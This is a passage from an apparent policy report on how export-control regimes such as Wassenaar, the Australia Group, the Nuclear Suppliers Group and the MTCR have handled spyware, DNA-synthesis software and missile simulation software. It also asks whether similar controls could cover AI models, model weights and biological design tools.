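The French proposal was far narrower. A system needed a licence only if it worked on a carrier-class network, such as a national internet backbone, and there analysed traffic at the application level, extracted content and data about messages, and indexed what it extracted. It also had to be specially designed both to search by personal details, such as a name or address, and to map people's relationships. In an article on IFEX (2013), a site for free-expression groups, Privacy International immediately warned that this entry might miss some of the most worrying systems, while the one on intrusion software might cover too much.

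At the same plenary, members removed from the lists the definition of "expert systems", an old AI term for programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning with hand-written rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) records that they deleted it along with an entry in the navigation category.

### Eight years to a US rule

Countries applied the new entries at very different speeds. Israel, which is not a member, applies the latest Wassenaar list automatically. South Africa is a member, but its law still referred to the 2010 list, according to New America's *A Guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, so the new entries had no effect there until the country updated the reference. The EU adopted the entries in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015). The United States took by far the longest of the major exporters.

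| Date | Event | Time since agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2013 | Wassenaar members agree on the entries | – |
| October 2014 | EU adopts them | 10 months |
| 20 May 2015 | BIS publishes a draft US rule | 17 months |
| December 2016 | US attempt to narrow the entries fails | 3 years |
| 7 December 2017 | Members agree on narrower wording and exemptions | 4 years |
| 21 October 2021 | BIS publishes a new US rule | 7 years 10 months |
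| 7 March 2022 | US rule takes effect | 8 years 3 months |

The American draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), covered much more than spyware. It included penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks by attacking them, and it treated proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The bureau would normally have refused a licence for any item with "zero-day" capabilities, which can exploit flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

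Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a Korean phone and writes a short program to prove it is real. Under the draft, she might have needed a licence to send the program to the manufacturer, while criminals who found the same flaw would not have applied for one. She might also have needed a licence to show the program to a foreign colleague in the same office, because US law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export").

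BIS received almost 300 comments. Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye argued that the definition was too broad, because protective software also hooks into other programs and changes how they run. BIS tried to reassure researchers with a long list of questions and answers, but the EFF said this only added to the confusion (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The government eventually dropped the draft and decided to renegotiate the Wassenaar text.

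That was difficult because almost every other member had already applied it. A participant in the talks wrote in The Hill that all of them had, though South Africa may have been an exception. In March 2016 the US commerce secretary promised to seek removal of the controls on intrusion software. That December, other members did not agree even to narrower language, although the US had added security experts to its delegation. Wassenaar's lists change only by consensus, so correcting a bad entry is as hard as adding one.

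Members finally agreed on changes in December 2017. They replaced "operation" and "communication" with "command and control", which better describes what a spyware operator does, and excluded software limited to authorised updates. Most importantly for researchers, they exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting flaws to those who can fix them) or "cyber incident response" (sharing information about attacks). A note in the list preserves each government's right to check that exporters are not abusing the exemption.

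The exemptions did not cover all defensive work. Bromley and Maletta (2025) point out in *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for SIPRI, that these exemptions do not expressly exclude penetration-testing tools or exploits, which are code that takes advantage of flaws. Some governments appear to use the control-list entries to regulate more advanced versions of both.

BIS took almost four more years to write a rule based on the new text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lets exporters send these items to most countries without a licence. They still need one for government buyers in a long list of countries and for many private buyers in a shorter list that includes China and Russia. They can share items with private recipients without a licence to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, except in the most heavily sanctioned countries.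 The licence exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission. For the existing list entries that the rule amended, BIS counted 980 shipments in 2020 and calculated that only 120 would have needed a licence. In January 2022, BIS postponed the rule for another 45 days, to 7 March (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

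### Licences, refusals and continued sales

EU governments have refused few exports of surveillance technology. In 2017, journalists working with The Correspondent found that these governments had granted at least 317 licences in three years and denied 14. Almost a third of the licences were for countries that the US organisation Freedom House rated "not free". The European Commission's figures for 2024 show 293 licences and 13 denials, compared with 330 and 20 in 2023. Governments refused about 4% of the applications they decided, both in the three years the journalists studied and in 2024.

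A low refusal rate does not prove that the controls failed, because companies may not apply when they expect a refusal, and officials can attach conditions to a licence. But there is other evidence that questionable sales continued. Access Now, a digital-rights group, reported that Denmark had licensed surveillance exports to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other states, and that the Danish foreign minister attributed this to a minimal reading of the EU's criteria. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that EU members had continued to export surveillance technology to countries where it likely contributed to abuses. Outsiders cannot easily check individual cases because EU governments report the types of technology and the destinations separately. According to Quartz (2026), the Commission defends this as a way to protect commercial secrets, since only a few companies export these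 items.

EU governments received 320 licence applications for surveillance items in 2024, and only 18 were for intrusion software. That is surprisingly few, since Bromley and Maletta counted 16 spyware makers in EU countries, an average of barely more than one application per company. Some of these firms may sell mainly to European governments, and the 2013 entries do not require a licence for transfers within the EU. Others may export through foreign affiliates, or without a licence, as Gamma did.

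Most spyware makers are in countries that apply the Wassenaar control list. Bromley and Maletta found 43 makers in 18 countries, with more than half of the companies in Israel, Italy and India. By their account, only the two Chinese companies are in a country that neither belongs to the arrangement nor has copied the list into its own law. Sales continued mainly because governments approved them or failed to stop them. Governments also have a reason to keep the industry in business, because even well-resourced ones buy some of their surveillance tools from private companies.

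Catch-all controls have added little so far. Since 2021 the EU has had one for unlisted surveillance items that might be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. In 2025 Bromley and Maletta knew of no case in which a government had used it to require a licence or an exporter had reported a suspicion. Yet there were exports it could have covered, because companies have supplied forensic tools that fall just outside the list's technical parameters and so need no licence under the list.

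A few companies did suffer. In 2016 Italy revoked the global export authorisation of Hacking Team, a spyware firm whose leaked correspondence had shown sales to repressive governments. The authorisation had covered many destinations, and without it the firm had to seek a separate licence for each customer outside the EU. FinFisher, the Munich company that had taken over FinSpy, became insolvent in 2022. The following year German prosecutors charged four of its former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. These cases are the best evidence for the argument that export controls gave governments legal power over the industry, because without a control list Italy would have had no authorisation to revoke and German prosecutors would have had no licensing offence to charge.

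Bromley and Maletta make that argument too, and add that applications give officials a record of who is selling what to whom. The critics' main evidence of harm concerns an American draft that never took effect. The original text was in force in the EU for about four years without the exemptions, and there is little sign that European security research collapsed. The controls did do some damage elsewhere. In 2015 HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers would have revealed new flaws to manufacturers, because it was uncertain about Japan's version of the rules. The critics were right about the draft, and their objections are probably why the eventual American rule did so little harm. But the controls' defenders have shown only that governments can now see and sometimes punish the trade, not that there is less spying.

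### What carries over to AI models

The clearest lesson is to write the research exemptions first. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities send one another prompts that defeat safeguards, examples of harmful answers and the results of uplift trials, often across borders. An entry for "technology" used to obtain weapons advice from a model would cover much of this work, as the 2013 entry covered vulnerability research. Wassenaar took four years to correct that mistake. Repeating it with AI would hinder the people best able to advise regulators on which models to control.

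The 2017 exemption would not fit AI perfectly. Researchers can usually publish a software flaw safely after a few months, once the maker has released a fix. If a tester discovers that a model can explain how to make a virus more transmissible, the developer can retrain the model, but nobody can fix the human biology that the virus exploits. An exemption for AI testing might therefore have to limit who receives the most dangerous results.

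A control-list entry for AI would need the same kind of exception for products on open sale that members made for encryption in 1998. But the limit members kept on mass-market encryption became untenable within a few years as strong encryption spread through ordinary commerce. A training-compute threshold would face the same pressure once everyday chatbots exceeded it. When governments freed mass-market encryption, they lost some of their ability to read other people's messages, but the public gained safer banking and private email. Exempting mass-market AI, by contrast, would lift controls on the products that might help a novice develop a weapon.

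Licensing suits spyware better than chatbots because a spyware company has few customers, nearly all governments, and an official can review each sale and consider how the buying government treats journalists. The 2021 American exception also depends on what the exporter knows about the user's intentions. AI developers seldom know their users that well, so licensing would work this way only for transfers of model weights or for a few large customers.

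Agreement should be easier for AI than for spyware in one respect. Members disagreed about spyware partly because they wanted to buy it, sell it or let their allies have it. Hardly any government wants strangers to get help with nerve agents, so officials would have less reason to approve a doubtful export. That shared interest might not be enough to produce a new entry on the control list, because members have reportedly found it harder to agree on emerging technologies since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The shared interest is also much weaker for AI that finds software flaws, which governments want for their own intelligence services.

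Export controls are better suited to AI model weights than to encryption code because weights are harder to reproduce. An encryption algorithm fits on a few printed pages, and a competent programmer abroad could type it in from Karn's textbook. Nobody can retype the weights of a large model, and training a comparable one takes a great deal of money and computing power. As long as the weights have not leaked and no one has published an equivalent model, a control on them could therefore delay a foreign buyer in a way that a control on encryption code could not.

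The free-speech argument is also weaker for weights, because programmers do not read them to exchange ideas as they do source code. It may be stronger for a model's answers, which are ordinary text. An American rule that required a licence before a chatbot could explain chemistry to a foreigner would be open to the same challenge that Bernstein brought, which the courts never finally decided.

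## The Australia Group and AI tools for biology and chemistry

In 2021 the United States took two months to apply an Australia Group entry on software that designs and builds DNA, compared with more than eight years for Wassenaar's entries on intrusion software. Australia Group members have since discussed AI at several annual meetings but have not announced any control on AI models.

### How the group works

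The group keeps five common control lists: chemical precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The two equipment lists also include related software and technology. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes how members divide the work of updating the lists. National specialists follow new science in the New and Evolving Technologies Technical Experts' Meeting. Licensing and policy officials then decide on most changes in the Implementation Meeting, usually without needing approval from the annual plenary. In other meetings, customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers compare cases and discuss suspicious buyers.

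The group decides by consensus, but members don't always have to meet to reach it. Once they have provisionally accepted a change, they can use a "silence procedure", which adopts the change unless a member objects by a set date. Australia permanently chairs the group and hosts its small secretariat. This gives the group continuity and spares it the trouble other regimes have had finding volunteers for the chair, but it also makes the group depend heavily on one government's energy and money.

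Members' licensing officials follow the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). They consider the buyer, the stated use, any middlemen and the receiving country's export controls. Some of the checks would suit model weights, such as whether the buyer can store the item securely, which for weights would mean keeping hackers out. Officials are also supposed to satisfy themselves that the buyer will not re-export the item without permission. That is harder with weights than with a fermenter, because the buyer can send someone a copy and keep the original.

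The group's "no undercut" policy requires members to consult a government that has refused a licence, but only for "essentially identical" exports. Exports are essentially identical if they go to the same recipient and involve either the same chemical or biological agent or equipment with similar specifications. The definition does not mention software. Suppose Japan refused a licence to send an institute a model that predicts how viruses mutate, and a Canadian company then offered the institute a different model with similar abilities. Canada would have no clear duty to consult Japan. If members added software to the definition, they would still have to decide when two models are similar enough.

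The policy also does not cover refusals under catch-all controls. A member could use its catch-all to block the export of an unlisted AI model to a suspicious buyer, but the other members would not have to consult that member before supplying a similar model. The guidelines only encourage members to share information about such refusals.

Since 2014, states outside the Australia Group have been able to declare that they will follow its guidelines and lists. Nobody checks or votes on these declarations, and they do not lead automatically to membership. Only three states have made one. Brockmann suggests that some governments see adherence as second-class membership, or think they already meet their international obligations without it. Many more countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, copy the lists without making a declaration.

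### The entry for DNA-synthesis software

A DNA synthesizer builds strands of DNA from a digital sequence, and an assembler joins short strands into longer ones. The Australia Group's pathogen lists restrict exports of dangerous organisms and their genes, but a laboratory with the right machine and software might make the genes itself. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave this reason in November 2020 when it proposed a control on the software in a draft rule, *Commerce Control List* (2020). The control would have been purely American, but US law requires the government to propose such controls to the relevant regimes, and the Australia Group took up the idea at a virtual Implementation Meeting in May 2021. Members adopted it by the silence procedure on 6 August, and BIS published its final rule on 5 October.

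The final rule (Federal Register, 2021) covers software "designed for" listed synthesizers and assemblers if it is also "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". The Australia Group's own list has almost the same wording. Functional genetic elements are, roughly, pieces of DNA that do something in a cell, such as a gene that carries the instructions for a protein.

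The entry combines a test of purpose with a test of ability. One commenter on the draft objected to "capable of" because an exporter might not know everything its product could do. BIS replied that a control limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would be far too narrow. The compromise is sensible because the link to a listed machine limits what the entry covers, while the ability test prevents a supplier from avoiding the control by describing its product as a medical tool.

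Because of that link, members can widen the software control without changing its text. In 2021 the entry applied to machines designed to make strands longer than 1,500 DNA letters with an error rate below 5%, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Final Rule Expanding Controls on Export of Biotechnology Software* (2021). The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) sets the threshold at 500 letters and has no error limit. Each amino acid takes three letters, so a strand at the old threshold could encode a protein of about 500 amino acids, while a strand at the new threshold could encode one of about 166.

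The software entry drew little opposition. BIS received four comments, compared with almost 300 on its intrusion-software draft, and one of the four supported the control. That commenter feared that people could hack a benchtop synthesizer's software to bypass the screening that stops it from making dangerous sequences. BIS expected about 15 licence applications a year and $230 in total added paperwork costs. Many of the applications would presumably concern foreign students and staff in American laboratories, since giving them the source code or related technology can count as a deemed export.

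Industry more strongly resisted the next comparable control, which covers automated machines that make peptides (short chains of amino acids). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS adopts new chembio controls, finalizes automated peptide synthesizers rule* (2024) reports that companies feared it would damage American technological leadership without doing much to prevent biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally proposed the control in 2023, the group's members agreed to it in 2024, and the United States applied it that December through BIS's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024). So the group can act despite industry objections, at least when the item is a machine whose output anyone can measure.

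The DNA-software entry covers very little AI. A protein-design model produces a sequence that its user can send to any synthesis company, so the model is not designed for a listed machine and does not build anything. The entry would probably cover an AI program that was sold with a benchtop synthesizer, turned a scientist's request into a DNA design and then ran the machine, but probably not a general AI agent that the scientist had connected to the same machine. Even the program sold with the synthesizer could be exempt, because the group's biological list has the usual exemption for public-domain and openly sold software.

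The list also covers technology "directly associated" with a listed pathogen, toxin or machine, the same broad test that applies to missiles. A chatbot's detailed, unpublished instructions for growing a listed virus might therefore be controlled technology, even if the chatbot was not.

### What members have said about AI

The group's deliberations are confidential, so the chair's annual statement is the main public record of them. The Australia Group (2024) statement mentions AI once, in a list of topics that also includes synthetic chemistry, DNA synthesis and automation. That year, members also updated the factors they consider before adding an item to the control lists, so the lists could adapt to emerging technologies.

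The Australia Group (2025) statement includes a separate sentence on AI, which reports that participants discussed emerging technology including AI "and noted both its benefits and risks". The June 2026 statement repeats the sentence, apart from a comma. Neither statement explains what the benefits and risks are or announces a control on models. Some of the benefits may go to licensing officials themselves. SIPRI (2025) suggests the group as a place where licensing authorities could compare their experience of using AI to classify items.

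The repetition does not prove that nothing happened between the two meetings, because much of the chair's statement is, as Brockmann notes, standard wording that hardly changes from year to year. Members may have discussed a draft entry privately, but they could not have adopted one in secret, because the lists are public. They were still changing the lists in this period. The biological equipment list is dated October 2025, and the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) is dated 12 March, three months before the plenary.

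The Strategist published the Australian proposal to prioritise AI in August 2025, less than three weeks after that year's plenary. The proposal would carry unusual weight if the government adopted it, because Australia chairs the group. But it is vague about what the group should do, and most of it concerns Australia's own laws. It argues that Australia must first catch up at home by introducing mandatory guardrails for high-risk and general-purpose AI and a system for reporting incidents. It also suggests that Australia look at its rules on DNA synthesis and new chemical compounds.

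### What a control could cover

Biological design tools are the most natural candidates for an entry on the Australia Group's control lists. These are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, sequences or organisms. Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 AI models used in biology and released since about September 2024, including some general chatbots. Most came from universities, and more than half came from the United States and China combined.

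| Feature | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Public code for running the model | 58% |
| Public training data | 46% |
| Public training code | 28% |
| Downloadable weights | 23% |
| Access only through a programming interface | 3.8% |
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |

The shares overlap, since a developer can publish code, data and weights together. They are also approximate, because language models extracted most of the information from scientific papers. Epoch's staff did check every reported safeguard by hand. The survey has little information on tools that drug companies build but don't release.

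Safeguards are even rarer in specialised tools than the table suggests. Epoch found them in 95% of leading general chatbots but only 1.4% of the other models. The few specialised tools that have safeguards mostly rely on further training or on leaving out dangerous data. Evo 2's developers, for example, excluded certain viral and other pathogen sequences. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry brief, warns that general AI agents may increasingly help people restore abilities removed in this way, or approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open software.

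The 23% figure for downloadable weights understates how many of these models would be hard to control through licensing. Other people can often rebuild an unreleased model if they have its code and data, and many of these models are cheap to train. About one in five of the models is a fine-tuned version of an existing one, most commonly ESM-2, a family of protein models that anyone can download.

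Most of these tools would be of little or no use to a weapon-maker, so the dangerous minority matters more than the average. Researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify that minority (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index*). They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced for maturity, availability and abilities that could be misused. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* records that 13 of the 57 received the highest rating, "Red", and another 15 "Amber". Several of the Red tools have functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade the immune system.

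At least eight of the 13 Red tools (more than 60%) are open source. The group currently exempts public-domain software, so a new entry could restrict at most five of them. The exemption would also give developers a perverse incentive to publish dangerous tools, since doing so would let them avoid licensing. Members could exclude high-risk tools from the exemption, but people would still have the copies they had already obtained.

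An entry would be more useful if it covered future tools before their release. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a list of named products would quickly become outdated, while an entry based on function would last longer. For instance, members could control tools that predict pathogen properties and tie the entry to the group's existing pathogen lists, as the DNA-software entry is tied to listed machines. Such an entry would miss tools for unlisted or new pathogens unless members worded it more broadly.

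RAND is developing an observatory that will continuously look for new tools and assess their risks. Only trusted government users will see the detailed results. The Australia Group's technical experts could use it to decide which functions to add to the control list. The ratings measure what a tool can do, but not how much it would help someone build a weapon. The uplift trials mostly tested general chatbots, so officials have less evidence about the specialised tools that would be easier to list.

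Members would also need a research exemption. The group's list exempts "basic scientific research" from its technology controls but not from its software controls. If the new entry treated models as software, a professor who sent an unpublished model to a co-author abroad could need a licence. International collaboration is common, and it produced 29% of the models for which Epoch had information on the developers' organisations.

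Controls are harder to write for AI tools in chemistry than in biology. Many of these tools design small molecules that bind to a chosen protein, which is how many medicines work and also how nerve agents cause harm. Drug developers routinely predict toxicity to avoid it, so a control-list entry on toxicity prediction would cover much of their software. AI could also weaken the existing list of precursors if a model found a way to make a chemical weapon from unlisted ingredients. Members discussed "novel production of chemicals" in 2025 and 2026, but the statements do not connect this with AI.

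Export controls could also cover data. A RAND report recommends protecting certain biological datasets as well as tools, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Unpublished data from experiments on how to grow or modify a listed virus may already count as controlled technology, unless the experiments are basic research. Data is a promising target if, as Epoch thinks, biological AI is limited more by the availability and quality of data than by computing power. But a control would have to apply before publication, and scientists normally publish their results.

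Members could also add high-risk AI tools to the awareness-raising guidelines at the end of the group's biological list and advise developers on whom to give access, without requiring licences. The guidelines cover a few items that experts propose to mention to industry but not control, including fermenters smaller than 20 litres and small agricultural drones. NTI has published a framework for such "managed access", in which developers sort tools by risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. A warning would not stop a careless developer, but it would reach universities that have never thought of their software as an export. If members later agreed to add these tools to the control list, they could make similar checks a condition of a licence.

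### The case for using the group

The strongest political argument for working through the Australia Group is that Russia is not a member. Brockmann reported in June 2025 that the war in Ukraine had affected the group less directly than the other three regimes, and that the group had been the most consistent of the four at agreeing on changes to control lists.

The group also has relevant expertise. Its technical experts already weigh the risks of new biological and chemical methods against their civilian value. Its enforcement officials have discussed intangible transfers, meaning exports by electronic transmission or personal instruction, at every plenary since at least 2024. The group's guidelines expressly cover both these transfers and terrorism, which makes it a better starting point than a regime concerned mainly with governments buying hardware. The experts may know less about testing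 AI models, but members could send people from their AI institutes.

An entry on the Australia Group's lists would also influence states outside the group. According to Brockmann, most states that have introduced export controls since 2004 use some version of those lists, directly or by copying the EU's combined list. No other AI standard would reach so many licensing offices through existing channels. American officials have reason to work through the group, since controls that apply only to American companies put those companies at a disadvantage. When the DNA-software rule came out, the Bureau of Industry and Security had already issued four rules on 37 emerging technologies since 2018, and it had controlled all but one of those technologies through an export-control regime.

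### The case against it

General chatbots are a poor fit for the Australia Group's lists because they are not specific to any listed agent and may also help with computer hacking or nuclear engineering. Four regimes could each define the same model differently. Brockmann warns that governments are already discussing technologies such as AI in additional forums, which leaves fewer people and less money for the group.

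A control limited to specialised tools would avoid this problem, but perhaps not for long. The Frontier Model Forum reports that AI agents can already choose and operate several biological tools in initial tests. Zakaria argues that the boundaries between specialised tools, biological foundation models and general AI are blurring. A licensing officer might refuse a licence to export a pathogen-prediction tool while a general agent helped the same customer assemble a substitute from openly available parts. The refusal could still be worthwhile because the substitute might well be worse, but the refusal would have less effect as agents improved.

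Open science limits the group even more. In December 2025 the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3 as open-source software. NTI describes it as about ten times faster than its predecessor. Academic researchers have good reasons to publish such tools, including checking one another's work and helping laboratories that cannot afford commercial products. A broad control would hurt these researchers much more than it would hurt a determined weapon-maker. However, one of the people NTI interviewed observed that a growing number of companies sell biological design through websites and programming interfaces without releasing the weights. These companies could check their customers far more easily than a university could check everyone who downloads its code.

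Many developers are also outside the group. It has 42 member countries, and the RAND researchers found tools from 76 countries, so at least 34 of those are not members. China matters most because it is one of the two leading producers. If members restricted a tool and a Chinese laboratory published an equivalent, the members would have burdened their own scientists for little benefit. Admitting China would require a unanimous vote, and the group has admitted only two countries since 2007, Mexico and India.

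China has instead led criticism of the regimes. The UN General Assembly adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many states understood them as accusing regime members of keeping useful technology from developing countries. Every Australia Group member voted against them or abstained, but Kazakhstan, then the group's only adherent, voted for all three. Critics would have a much stronger case against a control on tools for designing medicines and vaccines than against one on nerve-agent precursors. Controlling those design tools might also make outside governments less willing to copy the lists.

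Russia's absence doesn't make agreement easy, since the group still needs consensus and meets at most twice a year. Brockmann found that the group had made no major reform in ten years. He explains that many governments prefer outreach and catch-all controls for emerging technologies, partly because the technologies' technical characteristics are still changing and partly because the governments don't want to lose business. He also worries about American commitment, since the Trump administration appears to favour acting alone or with a few partners.

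His own modest recommendations are that the group publish more guidance, including advice for biotechnology start-ups on intangible transfers, and explain the limits of control lists more openly. When he wrote, the group published no guidance on specific licensing problems, although members interpreted the rules on cloud computing differently. He presented options for strengthening the group to the 2025 plenary. Guidance on AI tools would be a realistic first step because it would help exporters and officials even if members never agreed on a control-list entry.

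Chinese and Western experts have found some common ground on AI and biological risk. The INHR/CNAS trilateral dialogue's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* asks governments to consider whether to limit open access to the weights of certain models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. A Tianjin University biosecurity centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security both endorsed the recommendations. The recommendations are not binding, and they propose cooperation through the Biological Weapons Convention and new international dialogues, without mentioning the Australia Group. China and Russia are both parties to the convention, but it has no list of controlled items or system for sharing licence refusals.

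## The nuclear and missile regimes and their existing software controls

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) control software and technology as well as hardware. The MTCR has an entry for programs that simulate missiles, and engineers can now use AI to do that work.

### Two lists and two categories

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's first list is called the trigger list because exporting an item on it triggers a requirement for international safeguards in the receiving country. The group explains its rules in IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The trigger list includes equipment especially designed or prepared to process, use or produce the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. The dual-use list is more detailed and narrowly worded, and covers only items that members consider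 "significant" and "controllable".

The trigger list covers especially designed nuclear equipment and the "technology (including software)" associated with each item. An AI model would hardly count as such equipment. But because software is a form of technology under this wording, officials would not have to decide whether a file of model weights is software or technology.

The MTCR's annex has 20 numbered items, three of them left empty. Items 1 and 2 make up Category I, the most sensitive category, and the rest are Category II. Each item has separate parts for equipment, production and test equipment, materials, software and technology. The item on navigation, for example, has four software entries and one technology entry in the MTCR's *Technical Annex* (2024).

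| List | Main contents | When members may export |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear trigger list | Reactors, fuel plants, nuclear material, associated technology and software | After formal assurances from the importing government, with safeguards on all its nuclear activities |
| Nuclear dual-use list | Machine tools, special materials, test equipment, related technology and software | After officials have assessed the risk of misuse |
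| MTCR Category I | Large rockets and drones, their main subsystems, related technology and software | Rarely, because of a strong presumption of denial |
| MTCR Category II | Propellants, navigation equipment, computers, simulation software and other items | After officials have considered the individual case |

Category I covers instructions for building a large missile as well as the missile itself. Under the MTCR's rules, a larger system that contains a Category I item also becomes Category I, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. It is unclear how this rule would apply to an AI model trained on a secret missile design. Nobody can cut the design out of the weights, but a user might be able to duplicate parts of it by asking the right questions.

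### An AI model in place of a missile simulation

Item 16 controls software "specially designed" for modelling, simulating or integrating the design of the systems in Items 1 and 2. *Modeling and Design Software*, a chapter of an older handbook to the annex, notes that the modelling includes aerodynamic and thermodynamic analysis, which means calculating the forces and heat a missile will experience in flight. Design integration means checking that the engine, structure and guidance work together. The older wording combined the software with a type of specialised computer. The current annex lists them separately, but the test for the software is essentially the same.

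Such programs let engineers discard bad designs without building and firing them. But the software is in Category II, so officials may approve its export more readily than they could approve the missile's blueprints.

Engineers can replace a slow simulation with a "surrogate" model. They run the simulation thousands of times, varying the missile's shape, speed, altitude and angle, then train a neural network to predict the results from those inputs. The network's answers are approximate, but they take a fraction of a second instead of hours.

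Item 16 would cover some surrogates, since it doesn't specify how the software must calculate its results. A network trained only on one large missile probably has no other use, so it would meet even the MTCR's very narrow definition of "specially designed". Calling it a tool for satellite launchers would not exempt it, because Item 1 includes those too. A network trained on many kinds of fast aircraft and spacecraft would not be covered, however well it predicted the missile's behaviour. In most cases, coverage would therefore depend on the developers' choice of training data, which the entry does not mention.

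The training data might need its own licence. In an older version of the missile definitions published by the South African government, "development" covers every stage before production, including design analysis and design data. Thousands of simulation results for a listed missile would fit that description, and the surrogate's predictions might too. So an exporter could be free to send a general aerodynamic model abroad but need a licence to send its predictions for a particular missile.

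The same South African text limits the usual exemption for published and mass-market software to "general purpose" programs. On a literal reading, a developer could not free a missile surrogate from control by posting it online. The EU's exemption has no such limit, so a European developer might be able to do so.

Item 16 also leaves out small weapons. It would not cover a surrogate model of an attack drone that carries 20 kg over 100 km, although a small armed group could more realistically build such a drone than a large missile. Military export lists are broader. The 2009 version of the EU's *List of Defence-Related Products* covers software specially designed to model, simulate or evaluate military weapon systems, with no minimum range or payload. It also covers software "for determining the effects" of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, without requiring that the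 software be "specially designed". An AI model trained to predict how a nerve agent spreads through a city would probably need a licence under that entry, but a general chatbot that could make a rough estimate probably would not, because "for" still suggests that the software must be intended for that use.

### An agent that writes the simulation

A basic rocket flight simulation is simple enough that an AI coding agent can write one on request. The program adds up the thrust, drag and gravity acting on the rocket, calculates how they change its speed and position over a small time step, and repeats until the rocket lands.

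The agent has many other uses, so Item 16 does not cover it. But a program it writes specifically to model a listed missile could be controlled as soon as it exists. If the agent runs on a company's servers in one country and the customer is in another, the company may have exported controlled software that none of its staff has ever seen. If the customer has downloaded the agent's weights, the program is created on the customer's own computer and crosses no border. Item 16 was a sensible control when a missile programme had to get its software from the few people able to write it, but it does not restrict a general tool that can write the software wherever it is needed.

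The older handbook chapter lists 18 countries whose companies produced missile-design software. Sixteen are now MTCR members, and the other two are China and Israel, which NTI lists as an informal adherent. With so few source countries, most of them in the regime, a control on the software had a reasonable chance of working. Coding agents make the control less likely to work, even if every member keeps enforcing it.

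The rest of the MTCR's controls remain useful even if AI agents can write missile simulation software. A simulation can run perfectly and still be wrong, so engineers compare its predictions with wind-tunnel measurements and test flights. An agent cannot invent reliable measurements of a real missile. The controls on technology cover such data, so they may remain more effective than the control on simulation software. The controls on engines and propellants may also remain more effective, since a missile programme still needs to build the missile.

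### A nuclear entry based on ability

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list includes machine tools because they can cut the precisely curved parts that centrifuges and nuclear weapons need. The list also includes software that lets electronic devices act as the controller of an advanced machine tool. This software generally needs a licence if it can coordinate five or more axes of movement at once, typically three directions and two rotations.

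This entry suits AI better than Item 16 does because it depends more on what the software can do than on why someone made it. It would cover an AI model trained to control a five-axis machine directly, whether its developer intended it for bomb parts or dental implants. It would not cover a chatbot that writes the cutting instructions for one part, since those instructions only specify where an existing controller should move the tool. But if the part itself were on a control list, the instructions could count as technology for producing it.

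The entry need not cover every program that could help with machining, because the weapon-maker also needs the machine, which the group controls separately. But a user who gets advice from a chatbot may not need any other listed item until much later.

Controls on nuclear technology could also apply to a chatbot's answers. If a model gave a foreign user unpublished details of how to make a centrifuge rotor, the answer might count as trigger-list technology and require formal assurances from the user's government. Requiring assurances is reasonable when a government buys a fuel plant, but a company could not seek them every time a customer asked a question. In practice, it would have to stop the model from giving such answers at all.

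American law regulates help as well as items. *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a leaflet by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the Department of Energy controls transfers of unclassified nuclear technology "and assistance", the Commerce Department handles dual-use items, and the NRC licenses nuclear equipment and material. A rule about assistance is closer to the idea of weapons uplift than a list of goods is. But officials wrote the Energy Department's rule for companies and engineers who know what project they are assisting, and it exempts publicly available information.

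### The Nuclear Suppliers Group as a venue

The strongest argument for using the Nuclear Suppliers Group is that it includes China as well as the United States and Russia. If the group agreed to add an entry for AI models to its control lists, the American and Chinese governments would both be politically committed to applying the control, and neither could easily complain that its companies were losing business to the other's.

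The group still agrees on technical changes despite the war in Ukraine. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026) reports amendments to its lists after the 2023, 2024 and 2025 plenaries. Members can also undertake larger reviews. They began re-examining both lists in 2010 and had agreed on 54 amendments by 2013. They then created a permanent group of technical experts. Members can ask this group whether the lists take proper account of emerging technologies, so they could start work on AI without creating a new body.

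The export rules in the main nuclear treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would provide no basis for an AI control. As Tropepi pointed out, the relevant article covers nuclear material and equipment but not technology, such as reactor design information.

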